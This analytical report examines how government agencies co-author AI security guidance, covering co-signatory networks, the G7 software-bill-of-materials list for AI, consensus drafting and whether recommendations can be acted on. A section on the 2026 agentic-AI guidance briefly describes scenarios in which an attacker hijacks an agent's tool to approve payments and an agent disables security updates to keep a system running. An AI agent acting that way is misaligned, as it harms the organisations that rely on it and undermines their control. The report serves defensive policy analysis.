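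A second edition of the guide followed in October with eight more signatories. CISA lists two from Japan, one each from Czechia, Israel, Norway, Singapore and South Korea, and a network of incident response teams under the Organization of American States. The network includes government teams from 21 countries, but its seal on the guide does not mean that all 21 governments endorsed it.

CISA used the six months between editions to collect comments from hundreds of people, companies and non-profits. The second edition kept the original three principles and expanded on them. Agencies that joined for that edition could therefore influence how the principles were explained, but the founding agencies had already chosen the principles. Settling the principles first saves the lead agency time but leaves later partners with less ownership of the text.

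Still, some of the newcomers did more than add their emblems and promised to help the guidance reach the people it addresses. A South Korean official announced plans for a Korean version, and the head of Israel's agency promised to encourage Israeli manufacturers to adopt the guidance.

The larger coalition was also useful for the next project. All six new countries signed the 2023 Guidelines the following month, as did every one of the original seven except the Netherlands. These twelve governments signed two related documents within weeks of each other, so they probably made something closer to one decision than two, which is a reason for caution when counting support.

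The minimum elements for a software bill of materials gained co-authors in the same way over a longer period. A US Commerce Department agency published the first version alone in 2021. CISA released a revised draft for comment in August 2025, and the July 2026 version had 15 foreign agencies as co-authors.

### What a co-authorship study can and cannot show

CISA now usually publishes its threat advisories jointly. Greene, then the agency's head of cyber security, wrote in *United in Cyber Defense* that CISA published more than 90 per cent of its 2024 cyber security advisories jointly with partners. These partners include the NSA and the FBI, so the share with a foreign co-signatory may be lower. The figure also covers only advisories, which were a small part of the more than 1,300 products CISA released that year.

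In *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?*, Canbaz, Otal and colleagues (2025) used such advisories to work out which agencies keep the network connected. They listed every agency on nine advisories published between November 2024 and August 2025, then linked any two agencies that had signed the same advisory. The resulting network had 41 agencies and 442 links.

Canbaz and colleagues measured how central each agency was in several ways. The simplest is degree, the number of other agencies with which it has signed at least once. CISA and the FBI each scored 40, the maximum, because they signed all nine advisories. The NSA and the British and Australian centres followed with 38. The same five agencies also scored highest on betweenness, which is how often an agency lies on the shortest path between two others that have no direct tie. Canbaz and colleagues conclude that the three US agencies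 are the backbone of the coalition and that losing a hub such as CISA would hurt coordination.

Canbaz and colleagues also found a tightly connected core of agencies, each with ties to at least 22 others in the core. This group, called a 22-core, is what remains after repeatedly removing agencies with fewer than 22 ties to those still in the network. It includes the five leading agencies and several European services, and the researchers took it as a sign of a robust coalition.

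Both findings depend heavily on the choice of documents. The advisories came from CISA's own archive, so CISA's perfect score is weak evidence of who coordinates cyber defence elsewhere. Canbaz and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that where they looked only partly explains the prominence of US agencies in multinational documents. Nine documents that CISA signed cannot show whether they are right. The FBI's place on all nine is more informative, because nothing about the archive required it. Another problem is that the researchers chose these nine from CISA's 14 joint advisories in the period partly for the variety of their co-authors, which is close to what they wanted to measure.

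One document can also account for most of the network. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory of August 2025, has 23 signatories from 13 countries. Canbaz and colleagues give its code, AA25-239A, as an example of the identifiers they recorded, so it is almost certainly in the sample. Among n signatories there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and for this advisory that means

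23 × 22 / 2 = 253 ties,

or 57 per cent of the total. Each signatory also has a tie to the 22 others, which makes the document a 22-core all by itself. A single round of signatures would have produced the same core even if the 23 agencies had never worked together before or since.

This also helps explain the study's most surprising result. Canbaz and colleagues were struck that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, and the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, ranked above some Five Eyes agencies. They suggest specialisation or the quality of the services' work as possible reasons. When repeat signatures count separately, each service scores 39, and 22 of those points come from the August advisory.

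A different choice of documents could have changed the ranking. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), published in May, has 21 signatories, including the BfV and the MIVD. If the sample had included it, those two services would have scored at least 42, so the researchers either left it out or counted signatories differently. France's ANSSI signed the May advisory but not the August one, so its apparent importance would depend heavily on which of the two a researcher included.

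Threat advisories also differ politically from AI guidance. A government that co-signs an advisory on Chinese or Russian hacking publicly accuses another state, while one that signs guidance on securing AI systems does not. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026), a study of joint accusations, counts 20 cases between 2015 and 2025 and finds that coalitions have become broader. Norway, Singapore and South Korea all signed the 2023 Guidelines, but none of them signed the advisory on China. The network of Canbaz and colleagues is therefore better evidence of who will confront an attacker alongside the United States than of who will agree on how to document a model.

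### Dependence on US agencies

By a rough count, US agencies signed eight of the ten main AI documents (the nine listed in the opening section plus the French-led paper of February 2025) and led or co-led four or five. They did not sign the Franco-German paper on LLMs or the French-led paper, which still attracted 19 countries. This small sample suggests that US agencies are the most common partners but that a wide coalition can form without them.

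CISA has become a less certain partner. About a third of its staff left in 2025, and the US government also cut much of its support for election cyber security. Canbaz and colleagues use the election cuts to argue that joint work on a subject may suffer when a central agency gives it up.

In October 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", that leaves out CISA. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had been doing much of that work, so a foreign agency that wants American backing for a draft may now have to ask which part of the government can give it.

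CISA still works with others. It brought together 17 partners for the July 2026 document on software bills of materials, although the United Kingdom, its co-developer on the 2023 Guidelines, was not among them. An October text looks more inward because it had no foreign co-signatories. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes its ten voluntary practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA, which had covered AI agents with their Five Eyes partners about six months earlier. One American document is weak evidence of a retreat from joint work, and the agencies may have wanted to publish fast after a summer of incidents. The evidence will be stronger if the next few AI texts also appear without foreign co-signatories.

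The United States is due to take over the G7 presidency in 2027, and with it the chair of the cyber security group. The chair has a lot of influence over what the group works on, so a year of weak American interest could leave the group with little new to publish. A keen American chair could give US agencies a central role again.

Projects already under way are less exposed to a change of G7 presidency. The Italian and German agencies, for example, negotiated the AI bill of materials under the Canadian and then the French presidency (ANSSI, *G7*, 2026). A drafter worried about the 2027 presidency could likewise have two members other than the chair lead the drafting.

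### The countries outside

The British-led coalition of 2023 and the French-led one of 2025 together cover 27 countries, leaving out 166 members of the United Nations, including China, Russia and nearly all of Africa and Latin America. Nigeria is the only African signatory of the 2023 Guidelines and Chile the only Latin American one, and neither joined the French-led paper. The published lists don't show which countries declined an invitation and which never received one, though the result may be much the same for a small agency with no AI specialists.

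It is hard to imagine CISA and the NCSC, which developed the 2023 Guidelines, showing an early draft to China or Russia, or either government wanting its emblem next to theirs. Both agencies signed the August 2025 advisory, which linked attacks on telecommunications networks to three Chinese companies that supply China's intelligence services and armed forces. They also signed the May advisory, which blamed a unit of Russian military intelligence.

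China did join the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, a few weeks before the Guidelines appeared without its signature. The declaration names cyber security among the areas where advanced AI could do serious harm. China apparently finds it easier to accept a political statement about the problem from a meeting it attended than a list of instructions from a group of Western security agencies.

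China has also written its own text, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260, the national standards committee for cyber security, published it in September 2024 and a second version followed a year later. Like the 2023 Guidelines, the framework is not binding. Much of the first version overlaps with the Guidelines. It warns about poisoned training data, backdoors, stolen models and weak points in the supply chain, and gives separate advice to developers, service providers and users.

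The differences are partly in scope. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the framework also covers harmful content, ethical problems and the effect of AI on public opinion. Other differences are political. The committee lists foreign export restrictions that cut off chips and software among the supply chain risks. The United States, which restricts the export of advanced chips to China, could not easily co-sign that passage. A company that sells in both markets can probably follow most of the technical advice in both texts, even though they differ on who is causing the danger.

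The UN has tried to give everybody else a place to talk. In resolution 79/325, of August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies on AI:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. It summarises research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and its reports are not supposed to prescribe policy.
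- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested parties. The resolution scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI. Neither is responsible for writing technical security guidance, so they do not compete directly with the agencies. The panel could still help a later document by establishing which risks scientists from many countries agree on, and the dialogue could let governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's say what is missing from texts that others wrote.

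### Whether a club's text can be an international norm

Critics can fairly object that a text written for everyone by a small group of similar governments is not an international norm. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (2025) describes the group as built on shared values and interests and calls its members "like-minded". The NCSC's description of the 2023 Guidelines as global is also questionable, given a list of only 18 countries.

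Scholars disagree about what counts as multilateralism. Natorski cites a classic definition, coordination among three or more states on general principles, which even the Five Eyes would meet. He also cites the political scientist Vincent Pouliot, who requires an inclusive and institutionalised dialogue and distinguishes it from small groups and coalitions of the willing. Of the five forums, only the UN clearly meets Pouliot's definition.

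Defenders of clubs reply that somebody has to go first. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles taken from them. Software bills of materials are an example closer to security. After the United States published minimum elements for them in 2021, India's incident response agency, CERT-In, issued its own technical guidelines, which also cover AI. In 2026, CERT-In became a co-author of the American text.

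But these examples also support the critics. The OECD principles spread to China and Russia through a forum that included both countries, and the norm against commercial hacking began with a deal between the United States and China. On AI security, the agencies have mostly added signatories one friendly government at a time. India is the most important addition so far, but the signatories remain far below the rough tipping point of a third of all states.

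The 2023 Guidelines are therefore better described as the signatories' proposal for an international norm than as a norm already in force. China's framework gives similar advice, but this is weak evidence of the Guidelines' influence, because Chinese engineers could have identified data poisoning as a risk without the NCSC. Much better evidence would be a regulator in a country that signed none of the joint documents, such as Brazil or Indonesia, adopting one of the recommendations in its own advice and citing the Guidelines as the reason.

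## Drafting and agreeing the text

After choosing its partners, a lead agency has to produce a text that all of them will sign. Agencies seldom publish their drafts or the comments on them, so outsiders piece the process together from introductions, press releases and meeting statements. The best-documented case is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's work on the software bill of materials for AI (SBOM for AI), which ended in May 2026 with the minimum elements that the group thinks an SBOM for AI should contain.

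| Step | What happened with the SBOM for AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a scope | The group endorsed a concept paper in Ottawa in May 2025 | Documented |
| Circulate a draft | Italy and Germany led the work, but no draft is public | Inferred |
| Collect comments | Experts worked on the list from August 2025 to February 2026 | Dates documented, comments not |
| Settle the wording | The group decided by consensus in virtual and hybrid meetings | Documented, without details |
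| Clear the text with each government | At least ten weeks passed between the end of the expert work and publication | Inferred |
| Publish together | The agencies released the text on 12 May 2026 | Documented |

According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, officials in Ottawa called their concept paper "Food for Thought" and wanted to take account of similar projects elsewhere to avoid duplicating them. The paper came out on 12 June as BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The copy on the Italian agency's website has "19may2025" and "clean" in its file name. Officials usually call a copy clean once they have removed the tracked changes, so some editing probably continued for about a week after the endorsement.

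Clearance is the least visible step. Each agency would have had time to consult its lawyers and other ministries in the ten weeks before publication, but the delay could also have had routine causes, such as layout or scheduling.

Japan's economy and trade ministry, METI (2025), says that it and CISA led the drafting of a similar joint document, on SBOMs for ordinary software, from 2024, and that authorities from 15 countries signed it in September 2025. METI already had material to work from, having published its own guide in 2023 and revised it in 2024, drawing on discussions with experts and industry associations. Two Japanese bodies signed the joint document, METI and the National Cybersecurity Office, which suggests that a draft may need approval from several offices within one government. Agency heads also supplied quotations for the launch, which CISA collected in *Statements of Support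 on A Shared Vision of SBOM for Cybersecurity*, so they must have known the date and the rough content in advance.

Both projects began with a short document on why SBOMs are useful and left the technical detail for later. METI describes the 2025 text as "simple guidance" that presents a common understanding. A government can therefore support the aim before its experts have agreed on any data fields, and once it has done so publicly, it will find it awkward to withdraw from the detailed talks. But developers can do very little with the first document.

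### From headings to fifty elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls the broad headings of its 2025 concept paper clusters, and the final text has seven of them.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: who made it, when and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components and the flow of data between them |
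| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, hash, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational figures such as uptime |

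That makes 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 in *Driving AI Transparency*. These are in addition to the elements any software SBOM should have, because an AI system is also software.

The group reports that it adjusted some of the original clusters, removed others and added new ones, but does not say which ones, who asked for the changes or why. The clearest difference from 2025 is therefore the level of detail. The experts described every element and added examples for the less obvious ones. Dataset provenance, for instance, covers the sources of the data, the collection method (such as web crawling), the cleaning and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, how the creator generated it.

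If researchers discovered that an attacker had planted harmful examples in a public dataset, a hospital with an SBOM for each of its AI systems could search the SBOMs for the dataset's name and hash. It could then use each model's lineage records to look for models fine-tuned from an affected one. Without those records, it would have to ask every supplier and wait for replies. The G7 experts add that an SBOM is not enough by itself and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

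Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and Germany's BSI are the lead agencies in the usual sense, although France's ANSSI includes the text in its list of jointly led publications. The document names ACN and BSI as co-leads, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) congratulates them on "negotiating and adopting" it. A declaration by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) also calls the text "negotiated by Germany and Italy".

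### What "not mandatory" buys

The opening summary of the G7 text includes a disclaimer of a few lines. It has four parts:

- The elements "are not mandatory", so a company that leaves some out has broken no rule.
- They "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation". The agencies are not claiming the powers of a regulator, a standards body or a parliament.
- They are open to refinement as technology and the members' laws change, which means that no government has to defend the list for ever.
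- Some jurisdictions may already cover certain elements through laws or standards, or may be about to. A member with stricter rules at home gives nothing up by signing.

The group has not explained this wording, but the members' legal positions suggest likely reasons. Britain's NCSC is not a regulator, so it could hardly have endorsed a list of duties. The European Commission, which collaborated on the text, already had binding rules to consider. As Friedman and Leiserson note, the EU's AI Act calls for technical documentation of a system's architecture, training methods and datasets. The disclaimer avoids the question of which text would prevail if a mandatory G7 list differed from the Act. The law firm Morgan Lewis draws the same contrast between voluntary guidance and binding EU duties in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), and adds that the guidance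 could help companies meet some of those duties.

The agencies also did not have to settle arguments about the burden on companies. An official who thinks "dataset statistical properties" would waste a small company's time can still accept the item, because the company is free to skip it.

As a result, the word "minimum" loses much of its meaning. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, and Nick Leiserson compare the G7 text with the American minimum elements of 2021 for ordinary software. The American officials listed elements they considered necessary for an SBOM to serve its purpose. The G7 experts call their elements both minimum and optional, so Friedman and Leiserson find it hard to see how the list could serve as a floor. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Friedman says that "these aren't the minimum elements."

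Others in the field disagree, including Dmitry Raidman, chief technology officer of the security company Cybeats. He told CyberScoop that the guidance covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is needed and provides a clear baseline where there had been none. Raidman has built a tool that generates SBOMs for AI, so he has an interest in any common list. He and Friedman are also partly addressing different questions. Raidman is judging whether the list names the right information, while Friedman is asking whether a supplier can leave half of it out and still meet the guidance, as the disclaimer allows.

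I think Friedman is right about the wording, and the agencies could have fixed it cheaply.

A voluntary text can still contain a strict definition. The agencies could have written that nobody has to produce an SBOM for AI, but that a list without these elements does not count as an SBOM for AI. Every government could have signed this without creating a legal duty, and a hospital could then have asked a supplier for "an SBOM for AI as the G7 defines it" and known what it would contain. A strict definition would also have forced the experts to shorten the list, since few of them would have called all 50 elements essential.

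Even the signatories do not always keep to the disclaimer. The day after publication, ANSSI's English page described the elements as "minimum requirements". This may be just a loose translation, but a developer who read only that page would think the text was stricter than it is.

### How consensus shaped the list

Consensus means that a group goes ahead only when no member objects strongly enough to stop it. An invented example shows why this favours soft wording as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a firmly worded sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all n members accept it is

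0.9ⁿ

which is 81 per cent for two members, 43 per cent for eight and 9 per cent for 23. If softer wording cuts each member's chance of objecting to 2 per cent, a group of 23 accepts the sentence 63 per cent of the time. Real agencies think alike more often than this, and they usually rewrite a sentence instead of dropping it, so the numbers exaggerate the problem. But a lead agency that wants to finish on time still has a reason to soften a sentence before anyone complains.

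The G7 list is long, although consensus is often said to leave only the few points on which everybody already agrees. Even without its metadata cluster, the list has 40 elements. A volunteer group that worked on the same problem in public, with CISA staff taking part, was aiming for about ten fields, according to the minutes in SBOM for AI Tiger Team's *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*. The comparison is rough because the volunteers had not decided whether the ten would include ordinary SBOM fields. The disclaimer probably explains much of the difference, since accepting a colleague's favourite item is easier than arguing about it when nothing is mandatory.

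Some of the wording is vague. The G7 experts' examples of "security controls" range from encryption and physical controls to training a model to withstand manipulated inputs. Two suppliers could both fill in this element honestly and give a customer nothing to compare. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman said that he liked a lot of the clusters but that many were "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations.

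Yet other parts of the same text are very exact. The experts name the internet standard for writing a timestamp and the official register from which to take the name of a hash algorithm. Many of these exact details are in fields that software SBOMs already had. The description of a model's hash refers to an "executable component artifact", which fits a program better than a file of model weights, so the experts seem to have borrowed the wording from earlier software guidance. The need for consensus evidently did little harm to precision where they could start from a text that engineers already used.

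The vague parts may also be vague because the drafters did not know enough to be specific. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government summit on software supply chains in July 2025 were unsure what the minimum fields of an SBOM for AI should be, and said that everybody was doing it differently. If the specialists did not know, a majority vote would not have produced a sharper definition of "security controls" either. A drafter can check whether consensus or ignorance is the cause by looking for an agreed definition outside the group. If one exists and the group avoided it, politics is the more likely cause.

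Diplomacy is more visible in the advice on digital signatures. The experts recommend algorithms approved by relevant authorities and give American, international and European examples. No member had to accept another's authority as the only one, and a producer can still tell which algorithms are acceptable. The compromise is harmless because a company can choose between the sources.

Autonomy is the best example of a difficult point on which the text is silent. The group considered an element for how far an AI system makes its own decisions, which would help a customer judge how much damage a hijacked system could do. The experts agreed that this was relevant to cyber security, especially with the spread of AI agents, but did not include it as a separate element, explaining that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

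The American, British and Canadian agencies had already addressed AI agents, having joined Australia and New Zealand in publishing a document on the subject less than two weeks earlier. The larger group may have left agents out because the subject was too close to laws that its members were still working out. It recorded the omission and the reason for it, which gives the next drafters a place to start. Most joint guidance contains no such note, so a reader cannot tell whether the agencies disagreed about a missing topic or never thought of it.

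### Companies and the 2023 Guidelines

Less is known about the drafting of the 2023 Guidelines. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among the outside contributors. The public record does not show which sentences they proposed or opposed, or whether they saw the whole draft.

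The agencies had good reason to ask people who had trained or run large models, because few officials had done so in 2023 and some of the advice depends on knowing how such systems behave. For example, the agencies tell providers to treat major updates like new versions, because changing the data, the model or the prompts can change what the system does. Someone who had worked only with conventional software might not have thought to include prompts.

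The risk is capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Companies can do this just by explaining, often truthfully, that a demand is impractical. Some passages in the Guidelines would suit a developer that wanted flexibility. The Guidelines advise providers to release a model only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, but leave them to decide what is appropriate. They also note that strong confidentiality guarantees can be difficult or expensive to apply, and recommend certain privacy technologies only where suitable. ASIS International adds that the Guidelines are consistent with voluntary standards that several companies in the sector had already set.

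Other passages are less favourable to the companies. Under these, providers should give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge, build automatic updates into every product and let outside researchers look for flaws and report them. Microsoft had agreed only that July, after hackers broke into US government email accounts, to stop charging extra for some of its logs. The agencies kept the demand for free logs even though it costs vendors money, which is evidence against simple capture. But the demand also fits the objection of Downs and colleagues that negotiators choose commitments the parties have already made, because one of the biggest vendors had just agreed to part of it.

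The choice to hold the provider responsible is just as ambiguous. It puts the burden on the industry that helped write the text, but the broad definition of "provider" lets large developers share that burden with smaller firms that build on their models. The smaller firms, which had the most to lose from this definition, probably had the least chance to comment on it.

None of this shows whether the companies weakened the text. Soft wording could equally have come from the 18 governments, or from the decision to write one document for every kind of machine learning. The drafts would help to separate these explanations. It would be natural to suspect the companies' influence if "appropriate" replaced a specific test after they had commented, but not if the word was there from the start. A lead agency could guard against such suspicion by publishing the changes that each outside contributor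 requested, even if it kept the governments' comments confidential.

### Drafting in public

The volunteers of the SBOM for AI Tiger Team followed a more open process. They met every two weeks from September 2024 and put their minutes online. In spring 2025 they sent a paper on the uses of an SBOM for AI to a wider group of specialists, reviewed the replies, and scheduled a public comment period from 21 May to 4 June. They planned to accept or reject the public comments at a meeting on 9 June and to announce a final draft two weeks later.

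The minutes also include a useful way to sort comments. Editors can deal with administrative comments, such as spelling corrections, as they arrive. Substantive comments involve adding or rearranging material, which takes more work but leaves the argument unchanged. Critical comments would change the document's purpose, so they have to go back to the whole group. An intergovernmental draft needs a similar filter, because eight parties cannot meet to discuss every minor edit.

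The volunteers worked openly but slowly. In August 2025 they had no date for publishing their paper in CISA's library, because they were waiting for new leadership. At the end of September they were still matching data fields to uses. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rashno, Suriyawongkul and colleagues, 2025) describes another community effort, which extended SPDX, an established international format for SBOMs, to cover datasets and AI training. Its developers have done more than the agencies to make the information machine-readable. But in June 2026 Friedman and Leiserson still saw no broad agreement on which fields every organisation should provide. Friedman told CyberScoop that he feared a "fire, ready, aim" situation in which everyone was "doing slightly different things".

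Friedman and Leiserson blame part of this on the closed G7 process, which they say was not based on community input. They contrast it with the earlier work on software SBOMs, in which software companies, open-source developers and security researchers took part. Toolmakers signed up more than 24 SBOM tools for a CISA showcase in 2024, and one company's tracker listed 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. Open drafting probably helped adoption, because toolmakers knew the elements and had argued for some of them. But the 2021 text also followed a presidential order on cyber security, which would have drawn attention to it however officials had written it.

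The G7 experts may have been less isolated than this criticism implies. CISA, one of the seven agencies that published the G7 text, had staff in the volunteer group. Friedman, then still at CISA, shared the G7 concept paper with the group in July 2025, and a colleague contributed a spreadsheet that mapped possible minimum elements. Each group could have influenced the other. But a company outside the volunteer group had no formal way to comment on the G7 draft, and nobody was obliged to respond if it did.

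Consultation can also introduce bias, because participants often have something to sell. Two of the volunteer group's three leaders, Raidman and Daniel Bardenstein, had built tools that generate SBOMs for AI. Readers can see these interests in the minutes and take them into account, which is harder to do with the 2023 Guidelines.

The SBOM documents give little support to the objection, often made by agencies, that consultation takes too long. CISA invited public comments on its new minimum elements for ordinary software, as TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* notes, and still published the final version about eleven months after the draft. The G7 group held no public consultation and took a year from the Ottawa meeting to publication. CISA had an easier task, since it was revising a text from 2021, and the eleven months exclude the time it spent on the draft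 before releasing it. Even so, the consultation cannot have added much more than a few months.

The timing of a public consultation matters more than its length. If the lead agency consults the public after every government has cleared the text, it has to go back to all of them for each comment it accepts, and officials will be tempted to reject good suggestions. CISA asked for comments on its draft nearly a year before its partners signed the final version. The British government also consulted on its AI cyber security code before the code became a standard.

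## Writing recommendations that can be followed and checked

Governments can agree on a text that its readers can't act on. One test of whether a recommendation has become a norm is whether people are criticized for ignoring it. A hospital can criticize a supplier for this only if both know what following the recommendation would have involved. If the agencies asked for "appropriate" testing, the supplier can reply that its testing was appropriate.

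The best evidence that wording matters in a non-binding text comes from human rights. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines the Paris Principles of 1991, which describe how countries should set up independent human rights institutions. The drafters worded some safeguards firmly (with "shall"), made others optional or conditional, and left some out. Linos and Pegram checked 22 safeguards in 107 countries. In a summary for Good Authority, they report that the chance of a country adopting a safeguard rose from 55 to 74 per cent if the drafters had strongly recommended it. Weakly recommended safeguards were adopted no more often than omitted ones, and authoritarian governments may have cut back on them.

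This comparison is more informative than most. Negotiators tend to save firm wording for promises that are easy to keep, but a handful of people who did not represent states wrote the Paris Principles in three days, knowing very little about which ones governments would find easy.

Weak wording can also provide an excuse for omissions. The minister who introduced Chile's law defended leaving out the power to hear individual complaints by arguing that it was "not indispensable" under the Principles.

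AI providers may have less to gain than governments from looking compliant, but the study still suggests that a weak recommendation on an important subject may be no better than none. If so, the G7 experts lost little by leaving autonomy out of their list and explaining why.

### How much security advice is actionable

The UK government compiled advice on securing connected devices, such as cameras and door locks, from 69 documents by 49 organisations. In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) removed exact duplicates and examined the remaining 1,013 items. They call an item actionable if it involves a "known, unambiguous sequence of steps" that its intended readers understand how to carry out.

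In early trials, coders who sorted items straight into categories agreed only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore built a tree of yes-or-no questions, of which these decide whether an item is actionable:

1. Is the item clear, and does it stick to one subject?
2. Could it help security?
3. Is it more about a desired outcome than how to achieve it? If so, it is not actionable.
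4. Does it suggest a particular technique, tool or rule?
5. Does it describe or imply steps to take?

Further questions sort the actionable items by cost and by who could carry them out. "Encrypt stored passwords" fails at question 5, because the reader still has to choose a method. Specifying an algorithm and how to use it would fix that.

Only 320 items, or 32 per cent, were actionable. About a quarter of all items were unclear or covered several subjects at once. Another 21 per cent were actionable only by a security expert, and a small manufacturer may not employ one. The coder could give an item two labels, and one actionable label was enough for the item to count, so 32 per cent is a generous figure.

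All these figures come from a single coder. Barrera and colleagues, in *A Close Look at a Systematic Method for Analyzing Sets of Security Advice* (2022), report that a second coder rated 33 per cent of the items actionable, but they were often different items. The two coders agreed on 80 per cent of items. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on

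0.32 × 0.33 + 0.68 × 0.67 = 56 per cent.

These figures imply that both coders accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the recommendations, and that at least one accepted a little over 40 per cent. Most of the recommendations therefore fail even when one coder's acceptance is enough. The verdict on any single recommendation is much less certain, especially as both coders had helped to design the method.

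The method can also be used on AI guidance, since none of its questions depends on the product being a connected device. The 68 per cent figure does not apply to the agencies' AI documents, which could be better or worse.

Some AI security recommendations can't be followed because nobody knows the steps. In their 2026 guidance on AI agents, the agencies recommend using interpretability tools to reveal the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, but researchers cannot yet do this reliably. Barrera and colleagues argue that advice should not count as a practice if it depends on solving an open research problem.

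### What a standards body changed

*Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (Bellman, 2022) uses the same questions to compare a 2018 British code of practice for connected devices with the standard that ETSI, a European standards body, had built on the code's 13 headings by 2020.

| Text | Items | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| UK code, each guideline as a whole | 13 | 1 (8%) |
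| UK code, split into separate topics | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| ETSI standard | 67 | 29 (43%) |

Only one guideline, the ban on default passwords, passed as a whole. Splitting the others into single topics tripled the actionable share without adding any new advice. The guideline on software updates, for example, contained five demands, including that updates be secure and timely and that the maker publish how long they will continue. ETSI put such demands in separate provisions. It also added technical detail, which accounts for the rest of the improvement.

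Splitting recommendations is probably the easiest improvement for the lead agency of a joint document to make, because no government has to agree to anything new. Adding detail takes more negotiation, and even with the added detail, 38 of ETSI's 67 provisions failed the test.

British officials promised "practical steps" but also called their code "outcome-focused", so they could object that they never meant to prescribe steps. Bellman points out that a reader cannot tell which to expect. A later British code, on AI, has also become a standard with testable provisions.

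### Following a recommendation and checking it

A recommendation that names an outcome can still be good if someone can check the outcome. Barrera and colleagues give the example of removing the previous owner's personal data when a device changes hands. The maker can choose the method, and an auditor can check whether the memory is empty.

A recommendation can also be easy to follow but hard to check. A developer can easily follow an instruction to add at least 32 random bits, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. An auditor who sees only the resulting hash cannot tell whether the developer did so.

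Drafters need to ask separately whether a reader could follow a recommendation and whether an outsider could check it. If only the result matters, they can leave the method open, provided they describe the result exactly.

### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, has the longest list of recommendations among the recent joint documents. The Australian centre probably led the work, perhaps with the NSA. It is listed first among the authors, and both the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describe themselves as joining it, the latter in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*.

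The agencies are mainly concerned with agents built on large language models. Such an agent combines a model with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning. The copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did it.
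- Design and configuration: the system is insecure from the start. It may, for example, check an agent's permissions only when it starts up and keep relying on an answer that is out of date.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximise a system's running time might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structure: agents depend on one another, so an error or a false statement by one can spread to the rest.
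- Accountability: several agents contribute to a decision, and nobody can work out which of them caused a mistake.

The agencies' main advice is to treat AI agents as part of ordinary cyber security and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity and only the permissions it needs. People, not the agent, should decide which actions require human approval. Organisations should expand an agent's freedom gradually, assume it may behave unexpectedly, and prioritise being able to contain and reverse its mistakes over efficiency.

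Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the guidance as 30 pages long, with over 100 recommendations. The guidance has 108 bullet points on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and 14 more on research and sharing information. An appendix adds basic precautions to take first.

The agencies name an audience for each of the four stages and give most recommendations a line of their own, which Barrera and Bellman would approve of. But none of the 108 recommendations contains a numerical threshold or a time limit in days or months. In six of them, the agencies call for something to happen regularly or periodically but don't say how often.

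The most restrictive advice is also unclear. The agencies' introduction says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. Mayer Brown reports only this weaker version. The agencies also recommend extra approvals for "high-stakes actions", which an organisation following the introduction would hardly need. A bank whose agent prepares large payments for a manager to approve could therefore claim to be following the guidance, and a critic could quote the introduction to show that it was not.

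### What an auditor could tell

The table applies the auditor's question to three recommendations from the 2023 Guidelines and four from the 2026 guidance. The verdicts are judgements, and another reader might dispute one or two.

| Recommendation | Year | What an auditor could do | Can the auditor tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
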